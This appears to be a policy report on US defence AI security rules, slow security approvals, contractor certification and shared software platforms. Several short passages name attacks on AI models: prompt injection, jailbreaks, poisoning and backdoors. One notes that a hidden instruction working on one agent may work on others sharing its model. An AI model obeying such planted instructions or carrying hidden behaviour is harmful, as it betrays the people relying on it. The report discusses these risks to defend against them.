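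The department has started to address this. In November 2026 a senior official, Mark Gorak, said that AI would become a mandatory part of training for all its cybersecurity roles. He also said that the department was short of 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000 (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*). These figures cover many jobs besides assessment, so they do not show how many more assessors the department needs. If the training is only a short course, it might teach assessors what data poisoning is, but it would not enable most people to judge whether a particular model is safe from it.

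#### What the guide asks for

The guide takes its threats mainly from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI run by the research organisation MITRE. It lists 23 entries for systems in use, including evasion, model extraction and attempts to find out what was in the training data. It gives the same general protections for all of them: configuration control, identification, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. These should help against theft and intrusion, but none of them would help a detector recognise a launcher disguised with paint.

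It also lists more than 150 controls to consider while developing a model. Over 30 are general engineering principles, such as "reduced complexity", which is hard to apply to a network with billions of weights. A long list may help a team avoid forgetting something, but it does not show which controls matter most for the model being assessed.

Other policies set the standards for a model's performance, though the guide does call for tests against an opponent in realistic conditions. Most of the guide is advice, and teams choose the controls they consider suitable and feasible. It does not apply to systems already in operation, although the department encourages teams to use it when they update those systems.

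### The AI security rules that Congress ordered

Congress sought firmer requirements through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, which came into force on 18 December 2025. It has two main provisions on AI security, one on the department's own practices and the other mainly on its contractors.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the secretary of defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a policy on AI security for the whole department. The policy must cover an AI system's whole life, set standards for testing and monitoring, and include training for staff. The law names seven threats:

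- model serialization attacks, in which a saved model file is made to run harmful code when someone loads it
- model tampering
- data leakage
- prompt injection
- model extraction
- jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions
- supply-chain attacks

Section 1512 also required the secretary to review how well the department's current practices work and report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify security gaps and assess the risks from AI software that staff use, with or without permission, including models from hostile countries.

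U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for contractors that covers risks such as insiders, data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft. The strictest requirements must protect the most capable AI systems to about the same level as national security systems. The defence secretary must then make companies follow the framework by changing the department's contracting rules or taking similar action. The law sets no deadline for the framework, but a progress update was due by 16 June 2026.

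Section 1513 also requires the secretary to weigh the benefits of new security requirements against the harm that slowing AI development could do. Congress did not specify how to measure either, so officials could claim to have followed the law whether they chose strict rules or light ones.

Neither section lists evasion, although it is one of the most obvious ways to attack an AI system in battle. The lists are not exhaustive, so the department could still include it. But most of the listed threats also affect commercial AI, so a policy that covered only those would leave out much of what makes military AI different.

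The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the same law's ban on AI from DeepSeek and certain countries, which has exceptions for some research and military uses. It also describes a requirement for a team to develop a common way to assess AI models across the department. This requirement could help the approval process most, because officials now have no shared standard for what evidence to ask for.

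Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) welcomed these measures and argued that they could also help against people who train a model to act against its users' intentions. Apollo tests AI models for such behaviour, so it stands to gain from more testing, but poisoning and backdoor experiments support its concern.

#### What has appeared so far

There is no public sign that the department has issued the policy, the framework or the August report. In July 2026, a month after the policy was due, the CIO's public policy list, the Department of War's *Library*, still included the 2025 guide and instruction 8510.01 but no policy under section 1512. The department may have met its deadlines without this being visible, because some of the CIO's memos require a department login and reports to congressional committees often remain unpublished. But a contractor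 without access to such documents still has no public rules to work from.

Another difficulty is that the AI framework for contractors may have to extend a scheme that is itself changing. Congress told the department to build the framework, as far as possible, on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive government data on their own networks. In July 2026 the department suspended the second phase of CMMC, which would have required certification by outside assessors, but kept self-assessments, as Wakeman (2026) reports in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review*. By late October a task force had outlined steps to fix CMMC's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

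The wider process is also changing. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a five-phase approach to cybersecurity risk, although instruction 8510.01 was still on the CIO's list in July 2026.

New rules for developers who use AI to write code took effect on 8 September 2026 as part of *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction that covers software in general. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and test it as they would code written by a person. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Developers may not put the department's non-public code into AI tools that it has not approved.

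Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, and include this record in the software's evidence. If someone later discovers that a coding model had a backdoor, the department could use these records to find the programs written with it. But the instruction's stated purpose does not mention section 1512, and rules for AI-written code do not settle how to secure a targeting model. The instruction also leaves the intelligence agencies' authority over their own systems unchanged, so the drone swarm would still need its second approval.

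#### The fiscal 2027 bill

Congress could change these requirements in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027, but the act's final AI provisions remain uncertain. In October 2026 the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to add protections to the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The think tank's concerns extend well beyond cyber-security to include safety, ethics and legal obligations.

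Senators from both parties proposed a separate bill that month on the commercial AI models the department already uses. The bill would require the secretary to set reporting rules for large AI contractors and write voluntary guidance for them, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The reports could give the department information about models that it did not train and cannot fully inspect. The guidance would add less, because section 1513 already requires binding rules for contractors.

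## Why security approval takes long and what it costs

There is no reliable public figure for how long an authority to operate (ATO) takes. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories and found no baseline for the whole process or for any single stage. Without one, it is hard to check claims that approval is slow, or that a reform has made it faster.

The people involved also measure approval time from different starting points. Programme managers count from the contract award, contractors from the day they receive clear security requirements, and authorizing officials from the arrival of a complete package. If a company wins a contract in January, receives clear requirements in July, submits a complete package the next January and gets its ATO in April, approval takes 15 months by the manager's count, 9 by the contractor's and 3 by the official's.

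### The available figures

A cybersecurity firm that has assessed systems for several federal organisations since 2016 reported the longest approval times, up to 36 months, in an internal survey of 20 projects. In more than half of the projects, staff lost time waiting for credentials or access to a government website. Unclear or inaccessible requirements contributed to the delay in the projects that took over a year.

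Carroll does not name the firm. Only the longest time is given, so a single very slow project could account for the 36 months. Some of the projects may have been for civilian agencies. Organisations with simple systems may also have less need to hire such a firm, which would make its projects slower than most.

The Naval Postgraduate School's figures are more typical. In autumn 2024, its graduate students interviewed 17 people in the Navy and Air Force, including cybersecurity specialists and senior programme executives. Porchia and Finkenstadt combined the interviews with earlier research and estimated that approval takes 6 to 18 months, and 24 in some cases. Part of the process is a series of 17 consecutive tasks in eMASS, the department's online system for approval records, which takes from a few weeks to more than six months, depending largely on the quality of the documents.

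These are estimates by people who know the process, not measurements of finished cases. Seventeen people cannot represent two military services, and they may remember the worst cases best. Still, a first approval probably often takes about a year. Programmes that use the department's main route for buying software are expected to deliver a first usable version within a year, so approval alone could take up all of that time.

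Some approvals are much faster, such as an "ATO in a day", but Carroll found that nearly all of these involve teams that already had an approval, a relationship with an official and automated tools. They are therefore little help in predicting how long a newcomer will wait.

A third set of figures covers delays and cost increases from every cause, such as new requirements or technical trouble. For its 2025 review of 24 major business programmes, GAO asked each programme office about changes since January 2023. Seven reported delays of 3 to 48 months, with a median of 15. Twelve reported cost increases of between $6.1 million and $815.5 million, with a median of $173.5 million. GAO did not work out how much was due to security, so the 15-month median does not measure the delay caused by security approval. The medians also leave out the programmes that reported no such change, and 17 of the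 24 reported no delay.

### Time lost before the review begins

Carroll concludes that the early stages take a disproportionate share of the time for a company seeking its first approval. Carroll bases this on the experience of programme managers, contractors, assessors and officials' staff, so it shows where the worst delays may be but not how long they last.

Finding the right authorizing official can take a team months, and that official may then have no time. At least one programme at the Defense Innovation Unit faced a backlog of more than a year. Officials also tend to favour established programmes with stable funding, which puts new companies at a disadvantage.

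Some teams respond by "shopping" for an official, approaching several until one agrees to take them. This can waste time and weaken security, since a team in a hurry has a reason to choose whoever asks for the least evidence.

The team then has to find out what its official requires. Some officials keep their forms on internal websites that people from other services cannot open. Some offices handle unclassified approval documents only on classified networks, or mark blank templates as controlled information. Some secrecy is defensible, because an enemy who knew which safeguards an official neglects might attack there first, but this is a poor reason to restrict a blank form.

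These unknown requirements also cause trouble in contracts. Carroll cites a 2021 GAO review in which three of five weapon programmes had signed contracts without specific cybersecurity requirements. The contracts used phrases such as "comply with the RMF" (Risk Management Framework), and contractors told GAO that they could not tell what the government wanted. When an official later asks for something the contractor did not expect, the two sides have to change the contract, and money meant for new features goes to security work that nobody had priced.

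Even a requirement for an ATO can be ambiguous. Porchia and Finkenstadt describe a 2019 dispute over a Marine Corps web service, in which a losing bidder complained that the winner lacked the right approval. GAO, which also rules on such disputes, sided with the Marine Corps because the request had not required the approval to come from the Corps or the Department of Defense.

### Manual documents and scarce assessors

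Much of the work that follows is clerical. Programmes that run on an approved cloud service need its security reports for their own approval packages. Software could transfer the reports automatically, but access restrictions on the repositories often prevent this, so staff copy them by hand. The copies do not change when the cloud provider is reassessed.

Automated tools can produce some of the other evidence, but they cost money up front, and some contractors lack the skill to use them. Old software makes automation harder. One executive told Naval Postgraduate School students about programmes that had code from as early as 1995 and developers who often resisted newer ways of working.

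Several interviewees also complained about a lack of training. Most staff discovered their mistakes only at the final approval, partly because each office ran the process differently. Mistakes that an experienced colleague could have corrected in an afternoon therefore led to rejected packages and another wait.

The shortage of skilled assessors slows the work further, and other security staff also have gaps in their knowledge. The interviewees described one group who were used to monitoring physical servers and had to start protecting cloud platforms. It took six months to identify the gaps in the existing policies and begin to fill them. Authorizing officials cannot be experts in every system they review, and Carroll found that they often treat complete, familiar paperwork as a sign of a careful team. This rewards companies that know how the paperwork should look, whether or not their software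 is secure.

The number of offices involved adds to the delay, since each may have its own queue. At the Air Force's 42nd Communications Squadron, a request for software not on an approved list goes to a local board and then to a headquarters centre. Another centre checks the code and sends its recommendation to the squadron's commander, and the base headquarters makes the final decision.

### Why a queue can grow so quickly

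An office can have enough staff to handle all its work on average and still keep people waiting for months. A simple formula from queueing theory shows why:

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of packages the office can handle in a month, arrivals is the number it receives, and the mean time includes both the wait and the review. For an office that can handle 10 packages a month, the results are:

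| Packages arriving each month | Mean time in the office | Average number of packages in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 months | 4 |
| 9 | 1 month | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 months | 99 |

Between the first row and the last, the workload rises by less than a quarter, but the time becomes 20 times as long. In every row, the review itself takes a tenth of a month on average, or about three days, and the rest of the time is spent waiting. Packages wait because they arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others. An office with plenty of spare capacity soon catches up after a busy week, but one working near capacity is still behind when the next busy week comes.

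Returned packages make this worse because the office has to review them again. Suppose it receives 8 new packages a month and sends back one in six of those it reviews. It then has 9.6 reviews a month instead of 8. Each review takes 2.5 months including the wait. Counting repeat reviews, the average package spends 3 months in the office instead of half a month, plus the time its team needs to correct it. If the office sends back one in five, it has 10 reviews a month, which is its full capacity, and the queue keeps growing.

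Approving systems for short periods also adds work. Carroll reports that an authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. An official with 300 systems, each approved for three years, has to renew about 8 approvals a month before looking at anything new. If the official approves each system for only one year, that rises to 25. Renewals are usually easier than first approvals, but a cautious official's renewals can still make up much of the queue that new programmes have to join.

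No office will match this simple model exactly. It assumes that packages arrive at random, that review times vary randomly, and that one office handles packages in order under the same conditions for a very long time. In practice, offices review urgent packages first, managers bring in extra staff and some teams give up. The last row is the least realistic, because an office that started with no backlog would take decades to accumulate 99 packages this way. A long backlog more likely comes from a period of overload. If an office that could handle 10 packages a month received 12 a month for a year, it would end the year with 24 extra packages, or more than two months' work.

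### Unequal incentives

An authorizing official may be blamed for approving a system that is later hacked, but not for asking for another document, even if troops then wait another three months for the software. Officials answer to the department's CIO for security, but Carroll found no mechanism that made them answer for the consequences of delay. Congress began to change this in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Officials also do not pay for the safeguards they demand, because the money comes out of the programme's budget.

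Programme managers' superiors, by contrast, judge them on whether they deliver useful software on time and within budget. Successful security work is hard to notice because nothing happens when it works. Contractors, too, get more credit for a new feature than for a well-kept access policy. Both therefore have reasons to leave security until late, so the official is more likely to find something missing.

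The software's users may not support the official either. A military unit is far more likely to suffer from a slow network or a crash than from a targeted attack, so users may see a safeguard that slows the software as just another fault.

Officials know all this, which helps explain why some demand every safeguard before they sign. Managers then blame officials for the delay, officials blame contractors for incomplete documents, and contractors blame changing requirements.

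The department separated security decisions from purchasing so that pressure over costs and deadlines would not override security. Rewarding security officials for approving systems quickly would undermine that separation, because it would give them the same reason as programme managers to overlook weaknesses.

### What the delay costs

The most direct cost is paying for engineers, compliance specialists, scanning software and repeated assessments. There seems to be no public total of this spending for the whole department. Some of it improves security, but rearranging the same evidence to fit another official's template adds almost no protection and takes up the time of engineers who could be fixing flaws.

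The delay also affects the software's intended users, who must work with an older tool or none while they wait. A unit can manage without a better scheduling program, but people could die if software that detects drones arrives late. A programme can sometimes reduce the harm by getting temporary permission, such as the Navy's approval to test a system on its network for up to six months, though this helps engineers more than troops in the field.

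The approval process deters some companies from bidding at all. A small company may have to pay its engineers for a year before it can deliver anything, while an established contractor has other income and staff who know the officials. Cloud services face a similar barrier. GAO found that some federal agencies wanted to use new cloud services but would not sponsor them for approval because of the cost, including extra staff. This harms security if the unapproved services are safer than those already in use. The number of companies deterred is hard to measure because a company that never bids leaves no record of its reasons.

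Delay can also leave known flaws open, as in the intelligence officer's unverified account of fixes that went unused. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that the company builds the same services for commercial customers and secret government networks, but that the long approval process can delay more secure designs for the government versions. Amazon would benefit from faster approval, but the problem is plausible because an approval for the old design does not necessarily cover the new one.

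Teams can install many security patches under their existing approval without waiting months. Delays arise when an official might consider a change significant. Nobody has published how many fixes are delayed or for how long. Each delay is becoming more dangerous because AI helps attackers turn a published patch into an attack more quickly.

### Contractor certification

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers contractors' own networks and is separate from the ATO process. Both involve a choice between outside checks and easier access for new companies, and estimates exist for the cost of CMMC checks.

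The scheme dates from 2019. Phase 2 was due to start on 10 November 2026 and would have required bidders to hold a certificate from an outside assessor to win contracts, according to DefenseScoop.

The Small Business Administration, the federal agency that supports small companies, estimated that this could cost a small company up to about $593,800 (the law firm Troutman, 2026). *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) puts the total cost to small businesses at over $7 billion. Assessors were also in short supply. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that there were only about 100, while experts thought thousands were needed to shorten waits and reduce fees.

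The department suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026. *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (Stone, 2026) reports that industry executives had warned that the scheme was pushing small suppliers out of military work. MeriTalk reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's CIO, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and the shortage of assessors. Her office also linked the review of the scheme to the defence secretary's orders to speed up purchasing and lower barriers for smaller companies.

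The suspension may save companies less than the estimates suggest, because they still have to meet the same federal security standard, assess themselves and report cyber incidents. Companies that have been exaggerating their security save much more than those that follow the rules, which still pay for their safeguards and mainly save the cost of proving to an outsider that they work.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* reports that the department's request for comments drew over 1,100 replies, running to more than 10,000 pages. Davies said that more than half supported the pause, which is unsurprising, since many respondents probably worked for companies that would have had to pay for an audit. Respondents also complained that the department marks sensitive information inconsistently, which makes it hard for contractors to know which data they have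 to protect. Davies added that a certificate shows only that a company complied on a particular day, and that CMMC did not cover the machinery on production lines, which an attacker could also disable.

Supporters of outside audits doubt that contractors can be trusted to assess themselves. The Cyber AB's *Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI* argues that self-assessment has already failed in the defence industry. The Cyber AB accredits the assessors, so it has a strong interest in keeping the audits.

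Some other evidence supports this view. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors' self-assessment scores have reached a record high, but that contractors doubt the scores are accurate. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a similar pattern in surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell security products or services to contractors, so they benefit if contractors worry about compliance. But contractors have little reason to question their own scores unless they really doubt them.

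Katie Arrington, a former acting CIO of the department who helped to create CMMC, also opposes weaker rules. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, she argues that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard for contractors (Arrington, 2026). In 2025, she had called ATOs "stupid" and "archaic" because they judge software at a single moment although it keeps changing, and Davies now makes much the same complaint about CMMC. Her positions are compatible, because someone can want more frequent checks without wanting companies to check themselves.

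The outside audits were still on hold in December, despite the steps the task force outlined in October. That month, a Florida assessment firm sued the department, a day before Davies's confirmation hearing to become national cyber director. The firm argues that the department should have gone through public rulemaking before it paused the audits, according to *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026).

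The firm presumably loses business while the audits are on hold, but others support its legal argument. In *Rulemaking by Memo*, Rishikof and McLaughlin (2026) point out that the department suspended the scheme through two memos and argue that the suspension may not survive in court. If the firm wins, the department might have to restore the audits or follow a slower public procedure to remove them. Contractors therefore cannot be sure whether to pay for an audit now. Those who already have may feel they wasted their money, which gives companies a reason to put off preparing for the next security rule.

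### The case for careful review

Officials have good reasons not to approve every package they receive. Federal agencies told GAO in 2024 that cloud companies often lacked complete documents. Carroll thinks it is hard to tell how much of this is due to carelessness and how much to a confusing process. Whatever the cause, an official who approves an incomplete package does not know what risk the government is accepting.

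Some programmes have not done basic planning. Besides the two programmes without an approved cybersecurity strategy, GAO found that four of the 24 had no plan for "zero trust", a design that checks every user and device instead of trusting everything inside the network. The department's deadline for zero trust is 2027. Programme officials are also poor judges of their own programmes' security. Many thought their weapons were secure until authorised testers broke into them.

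The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the department, once recommended skipping all compliance work before approval. Carroll rejects this because a financial penalty cannot undo the damage if an unassessed system leaks sensitive data. For example, people whose fingerprints were stolen from the federal personnel agency cannot change them. A delay can also do permanent harm if somebody dies for lack of a working tool, but many delays waste only time and money.

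A security review is worth the wait if it reduces the expected cost of a breach by more than the delay costs. Suppose a review takes six months and each month of delay costs $2 million, for a total of $12 million. If a breach would cost $1 billion, the review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a breach by more than 1.2 percentage points. If a breach would cost only $50 million, the review has to lower the chance by more than 24 points, which few reviews could do. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much an ATO review reduces the chance of a breach. But they suggest that a long review could easily be worthwhile for a database of spies' names and a waste of money for a program that books meeting rooms.

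The comparison also treats all six months as useful. An assessor who spends a month testing a system may find a flaw that would have let an enemy in, but five months in a queue make the system no safer, and it may become less safe if attackers learn of new flaws in the meantime. The risk of a costly breach is therefore a good reason to test thoroughly and hire enough people to do it, but not to make programmes wait for testing to start.

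## How shared platforms reduce the work and concentrate the risk

Much of the work in a security approval is the same across programmes. A pay system and a mapping tool both need locked server rooms, encrypted disks and a record of who logged in. When each programme sets up and documents these safeguards alone, assessors spend scarce time rechecking the same things. A shared platform is a computing environment that the government secures and assesses once and that many programmes use to build and run software. Each programme then has fewer safeguards to set up and document, but an intruder who takes over the platform may be able to reach all of them.

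### How an application inherits its safeguards

Consider a small application that schedules repairs for Air Force lorries. It depends on three layers that other people run.

The bottom layer is the data centre, with its guards, locks, backup power and fire alarms. The next layer is the cloud, meaning the provider's servers and the software that divides them among customers and keeps each customer out of the others' data. The Air Force's Cloud One works at this layer and, according to GovCon Wire, runs on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The platform sits above the cloud and handles logins, stores logs, scans for flaws and gives programmers tools to build and release software. The scheduler's own code and data are at the top.

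Inheritance means counting a control as met because a lower layer already provides it. The scheduler's team does not need to inspect the data centre's locks, because an assessor has already checked them for the cloud provider. The platform inherits that control from the cloud, and the scheduler inherits it from the platform. Carroll lists firewalls, identity checks, logging, patching and physical security among the safeguards programmes can share this way.

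Some controls are split between layers. The platform can store the scheduler's logs and stop anyone from editing them, but only the scheduler's programmers can make it record who cancelled a repair. Somebody also has to notice if one account cancels fifty repairs in a night. The platform's staff and the scheduler's team may each assume that the other is watching for this. Carroll found that split controls make it especially hard for an official to work out what an earlier assessment covered.

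Giving the central staff more power also creates risk. Security operations centres, the teams that monitor systems for attacks, sometimes ask for administrator access to applications they do not fully understand. Carroll warns that with that access they could accidentally cause the kind of outage they are supposed to prevent.

According to Carroll, a platform can automatically satisfy more than 80 per cent of the controls required for an application designed to run on it. Carroll cites no measurement for this figure, and much existing software was not designed for such a platform. The figure is plausible for a simple new application, because many controls concern buildings, networks and servers that the application's team does not manage.

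### Platform One, Black Pearl and Game Warden

The Air Force created Platform One in 2018, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Platform One Tackles Next Phase in Software Delivery*. One of its main services is Iron Bank, a store of hardened containers. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, so that it runs the same way on different machines. To harden one, engineers remove parts it does not need, change insecure settings and scan it for known flaws. A team that needs a database can take a hardened container from Iron Bank instead of securing one itself.

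When someone discovers a flaw in that database, Platform One can patch the container once and offer the new version through Iron Bank to everyone who uses it. Each team still has to rebuild its application with the patched container and release it, so a slow team can keep running the old version.

The U.S. Air Force has asked companies to help remove parts that an attacker could exploit from Iron Bank's roughly 1,395 containers. It wants to use "distroless" images, which leave out most of the usual operating system tools. An intruder who breaks into such a container may find no command line, but engineers will also find it harder to diagnose faults. Iron Bank keeps records of where images came from and how staff vetted them, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Consolidation of Iron Bank Data Operations Team Requirement* (2026). Those records could show which programmes are exposed if a supplier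 turns out to have sold tampered code. But like any shared store of images, Iron Bank is an attractive target for a supply-chain attack.

Moving software onto classified networks is harder. Colonel Viola told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that Platform One needed a "cross-domain solution", a guarded connection that lets approved files pass between networks of different classification, for its planned secret-level environment. At the time of the interview, the Air Force had approved none for general use, and programmes could use Amazon's version only in limited circumstances. A shared connection would save each programme from arranging its own, but all their software would then enter the secret network through it.

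The Navy's Black Pearl shares its origins with Platform One. In July 2020 a Navy team began working with Platform One's engineers, aiming to launch a platform within 100 days. According to Black Pearl's own history, the platform launched on 14 September, 25 days early. The speed shows how much time a team can save by reusing another's design, but a flaw in that design could affect both services.

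Black Pearl provides a software factory, the set of tools a team uses to build, test and release its programs. The U.S. Navy's *Black Pearl Infographic* (2025) puts the cost of building a factory from scratch at about $4 million and the time at six months, compared with about $400,000 and three to five days using Black Pearl. The Navy says the cost figures come from a real customer's comparison, but it has a reason to pick a flattering one, and a single customer cannot represent all programmes. The times are for setting up the factory, not for getting a new application its ATO. The Navy's website for the platform, *Black Pearl*, also advertises uptime of over 99 per cent. At just over 99 per cent, the platform could still be down for more than three and a half days a year, for every programme that relied on it.

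Some companies run platforms too. Carroll mentions Palantir's Foundry and Second Front's Game Warden. Game Warden is for companies that want to sell an existing commercial product to the military. They supply the product in containers, and Second Front scans it and hosts it in an environment that already has government approval. A small company can therefore avoid hiring a team to build and secure its own government cloud, but it then depends on Second Front's prices, security and relationship with the department.

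The services have started to reduce the number of platforms. In June 2026 the Navy made another platform, Orion, the only environment where its programmes may use GitLab or Atlassian tools (Smith, *Navy Designates Orion DevSecOps Platform, C-SCRM Capability as Enterprise IT Services*, 2026). The order covers software up to impact level 5. Programmes with secret data only have to name someone to plan a future move.

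Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, said the change would give about 25,000 developers a common starting point. In Fed Gov Today's *From DevSecOps Sprawl to Enterprise Scale at the Department of the Navy*, he argues that a few environments are easier to secure than dozens, because staff become expert in the controls they use all the time. A software reseller sponsored the article, which contains no figures comparing security before and after the change. The argument is still a good one, because a team that looks after forty slightly different servers will probably forget to patch one.

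### How much work a platform saves

Suppose that 20 programmes each have to meet 400 controls. If they work separately, they carry out 20 × 400 = 8,000 controls between them. If a platform provides 320 of the 400, its staff carry those out once and each programme does the other 80:

320 + 20 × 80 = 1,920

The total falls by 76 per cent, and a twenty-first programme would add 80 controls instead of 400. Smaller packages could also shorten the queue for approval. In the earlier queueing example, an office that could review 10 packages a month and received 9.5 took two months on average to deal with each one. If inheritance let it review 12 a month, the average would fall to 0.4 months.

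This calculation leaves out the work of running the platform. Its controls have to suit 20 different programmes, and engineers have to keep it running day and night. Suppose each of the 320 controls takes ten times as much work as it would in a single programme. The total is then equivalent to 3,200 + 1,600 = 4,800 controls, still 40 per cent less than 8,000. With only two programmes, though, the platform would take the equivalent of 3,360 controls, compared with 800 if they worked separately. A platform therefore needs enough programmes using it to be worth building, and a military with many underused platforms could waste more effort than it saves.

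A shared platform also needs steady funding. The DoD CIO acknowledges that the department's software factories have struggled with inconsistent funding and with business models that limit their growth. If a platform loses its funding, all its customers have to find an alternative, whereas a programme that builds its own safeguards can lose its funding without affecting others.

Adapting old software adds to the cost. A program from 1995 may be written to run on one particular server and store its passwords in its own files. Engineers have to rewrite the password handling before the program can inherit the platform's login controls, and they may have to keep the old version running until the new one works. Platform One was still working on integrating old systems when GovCIO Media & Research wrote about it. Commercial products can need similar changes, and Carroll expects this work to remain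 demanding however the department reforms the approval process.

Some systems cannot use the platform. If 5 of the 20 programmes have to stay outside it, the total is 320 + 15 × 80 + 5 × 400 = 3,520 controls, and the saving drops from 76 to 56 per cent. Carroll doubts that front-line systems, such as drone swarms, fit the platforms that the services run now. The Navy says Black Pearl can send software from the cloud to such equipment, but the controls that the software inherited in the data centre may not hold there. A drone has no guards or locked server room, and jamming may cut it off from the platform's login service and logs.

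Counting controls is also a crude way to measure work, because the 80 that remain include those that depend on what the application does, which are often the hardest. If those 80 took up half of a programme's original effort, the platform could save at most the other half, despite removing 80 per cent of the controls.

### Shared infrastructure for AI

AI teams have another reason to share platforms, because they need large amounts of data and expensive chips. The department first tried to meet this need through the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which it set up in 2018. In August 2020 the centre hired Deloitte to build the Joint Common Foundation, under a contract worth up to $106 million. The Foundation was meant to offer data, development tools and computing in an approved cloud, so that a team could start work on a model without first getting its own environment approved.

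In 2022 the department merged the centre into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, now the Super Intelligence Office. Several services now do parts of what the Foundation was meant to do. The new office developed Alpha-1, a collection of tools for building and testing models. It also ran Advana, an analytics platform originally built to help the department audit its accounts. In January 2026 the defence secretary ordered the office to split up Advana, whose shared data services became the War Data Platform.

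Today, a team might get its data from the War Data Platform and use a commercial language model through GenAI.mil. The services can order cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders* (Gamboa and Nguyen, 2025) reports that the Navy placed orders with two of these companies in December 2025. The planned AI Arsenal data centres would add computing for classified work.

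An AI application can inherit many of the same safeguards as the repair scheduler. They protect its files and computers, but they do not establish that its data is sound or that its model behaves well. The difference is clear for a model that finds vehicles in drone footage:

| Stage | What the platform can provide | What the team still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Encrypted storage and a record of who changed each file | That the footage is genuine and covers the places and seasons where the model will work |
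| Labels | Separate accounts for the people who label images | That they labelled the vehicles correctly |
| Training | Isolated computers and a record of the code and data used | That the model did not learn a shortcut or a hidden behaviour |
| Testing | Storage that keeps the test images secret | That the tests resemble the war the model will face |
| Use | Signed updates and constant monitoring | That a painted panel or new camouflage will not hide a launcher |

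Even a perfectly secure platform will store footage that an enemy poisoned before it arrived. But if the platform keeps good records, engineers can trace a suspicious example to its source and find every model trained on that example.

Agents that share a model can also share its weaknesses, a dependence that ordinary software platforms have to a lesser degree. Two agents on GenAI.mil may belong to different offices and have separate passwords, but if they run on the same model, a hidden instruction that works on one may well work on the other. Keeping their data separate limits what each agent can leak, but it does not make either less likely to follow such an instruction.

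### What one breach does

If each of the 20 programmes has a separate system with a 5 per cent chance of a breach in any year, the expected number of breached systems is 20 × 0.05 = 1 a year. If all 20 systems move to a shared platform with better staff and a 1 per cent annual chance of a breach, and a breach of the platform exposes every system on it, the expected number falls to 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

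The platform reduces the average loss by four-fifths, but concentrates the losses in rare, large breaches. With separate systems, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one breach in a year, but losing all 20 in the same year would be practically impossible if the breaches were independent. With the platform, there is a 1 per cent chance of a breach in a year, but that breach would compromise all 20 systems.

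The shared platform is the better choice if losing all 20 systems together is less than five times as bad as losing them one at a time. If losing one system does 1 unit of harm and losing all 20 together does H units, separate systems cause an average of 1 unit of harm a year and the platform causes 0.01 × H. If the harms simply add up, H is 20 and the platform causes an average of only 0.2 units a year. The platform becomes worse once H is more than 100.

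For programs that book rooms or track training courses, H is probably close to 20. It could be far higher for systems that back each other up. A headquarters that loses its map can fall back on its messaging system and munitions records, but it may lose all three at once if they run on the same platform. An average over many years is also a poor guide to the first day of a war, when an enemy may use access it has been saving.

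Combining data also raises H. A list of spare parts or a duty roster might not reveal much alone, but someone who can read both, along with fuel delivery records and flight schedules, may be able to work out where a unit is going.

The 1 per cent figure is as important as H, and nobody knows the true value for any real platform. A platform that holds 20 programmes' data justifies more effort from an attacker than any one of those programmes does. If the extra effort raised the platform's yearly chance of a breach to 5 per cent, the expected number of breached systems would be back at 1, and the department would have concentrated its risk without improving average security. The applications also have their own weaknesses. If each had a further 2 per cent chance of a breach through its own code, the expected number would rise by about 0.4.

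The calculation is somewhat biased against the shared platform because it assumes that breaches of the 20 separate systems are independent. If the 20 programmes buy the same server software, they share its flaws, and an attacker who learns to exploit one flaw can attack them all in a week. Small programmes may also struggle to keep anyone with the skill to notice an intruder.

A recent breach of the Air Force's Cloud One shows how the damage can spread. Reuters revealed the breach in November 2026, citing five anonymous sources, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026). The Air Force would not comment. Staff had discovered the intrusion within the previous month or so, while upgrading the platform. Nobody has publicly identified the hackers or established that they stole anything.

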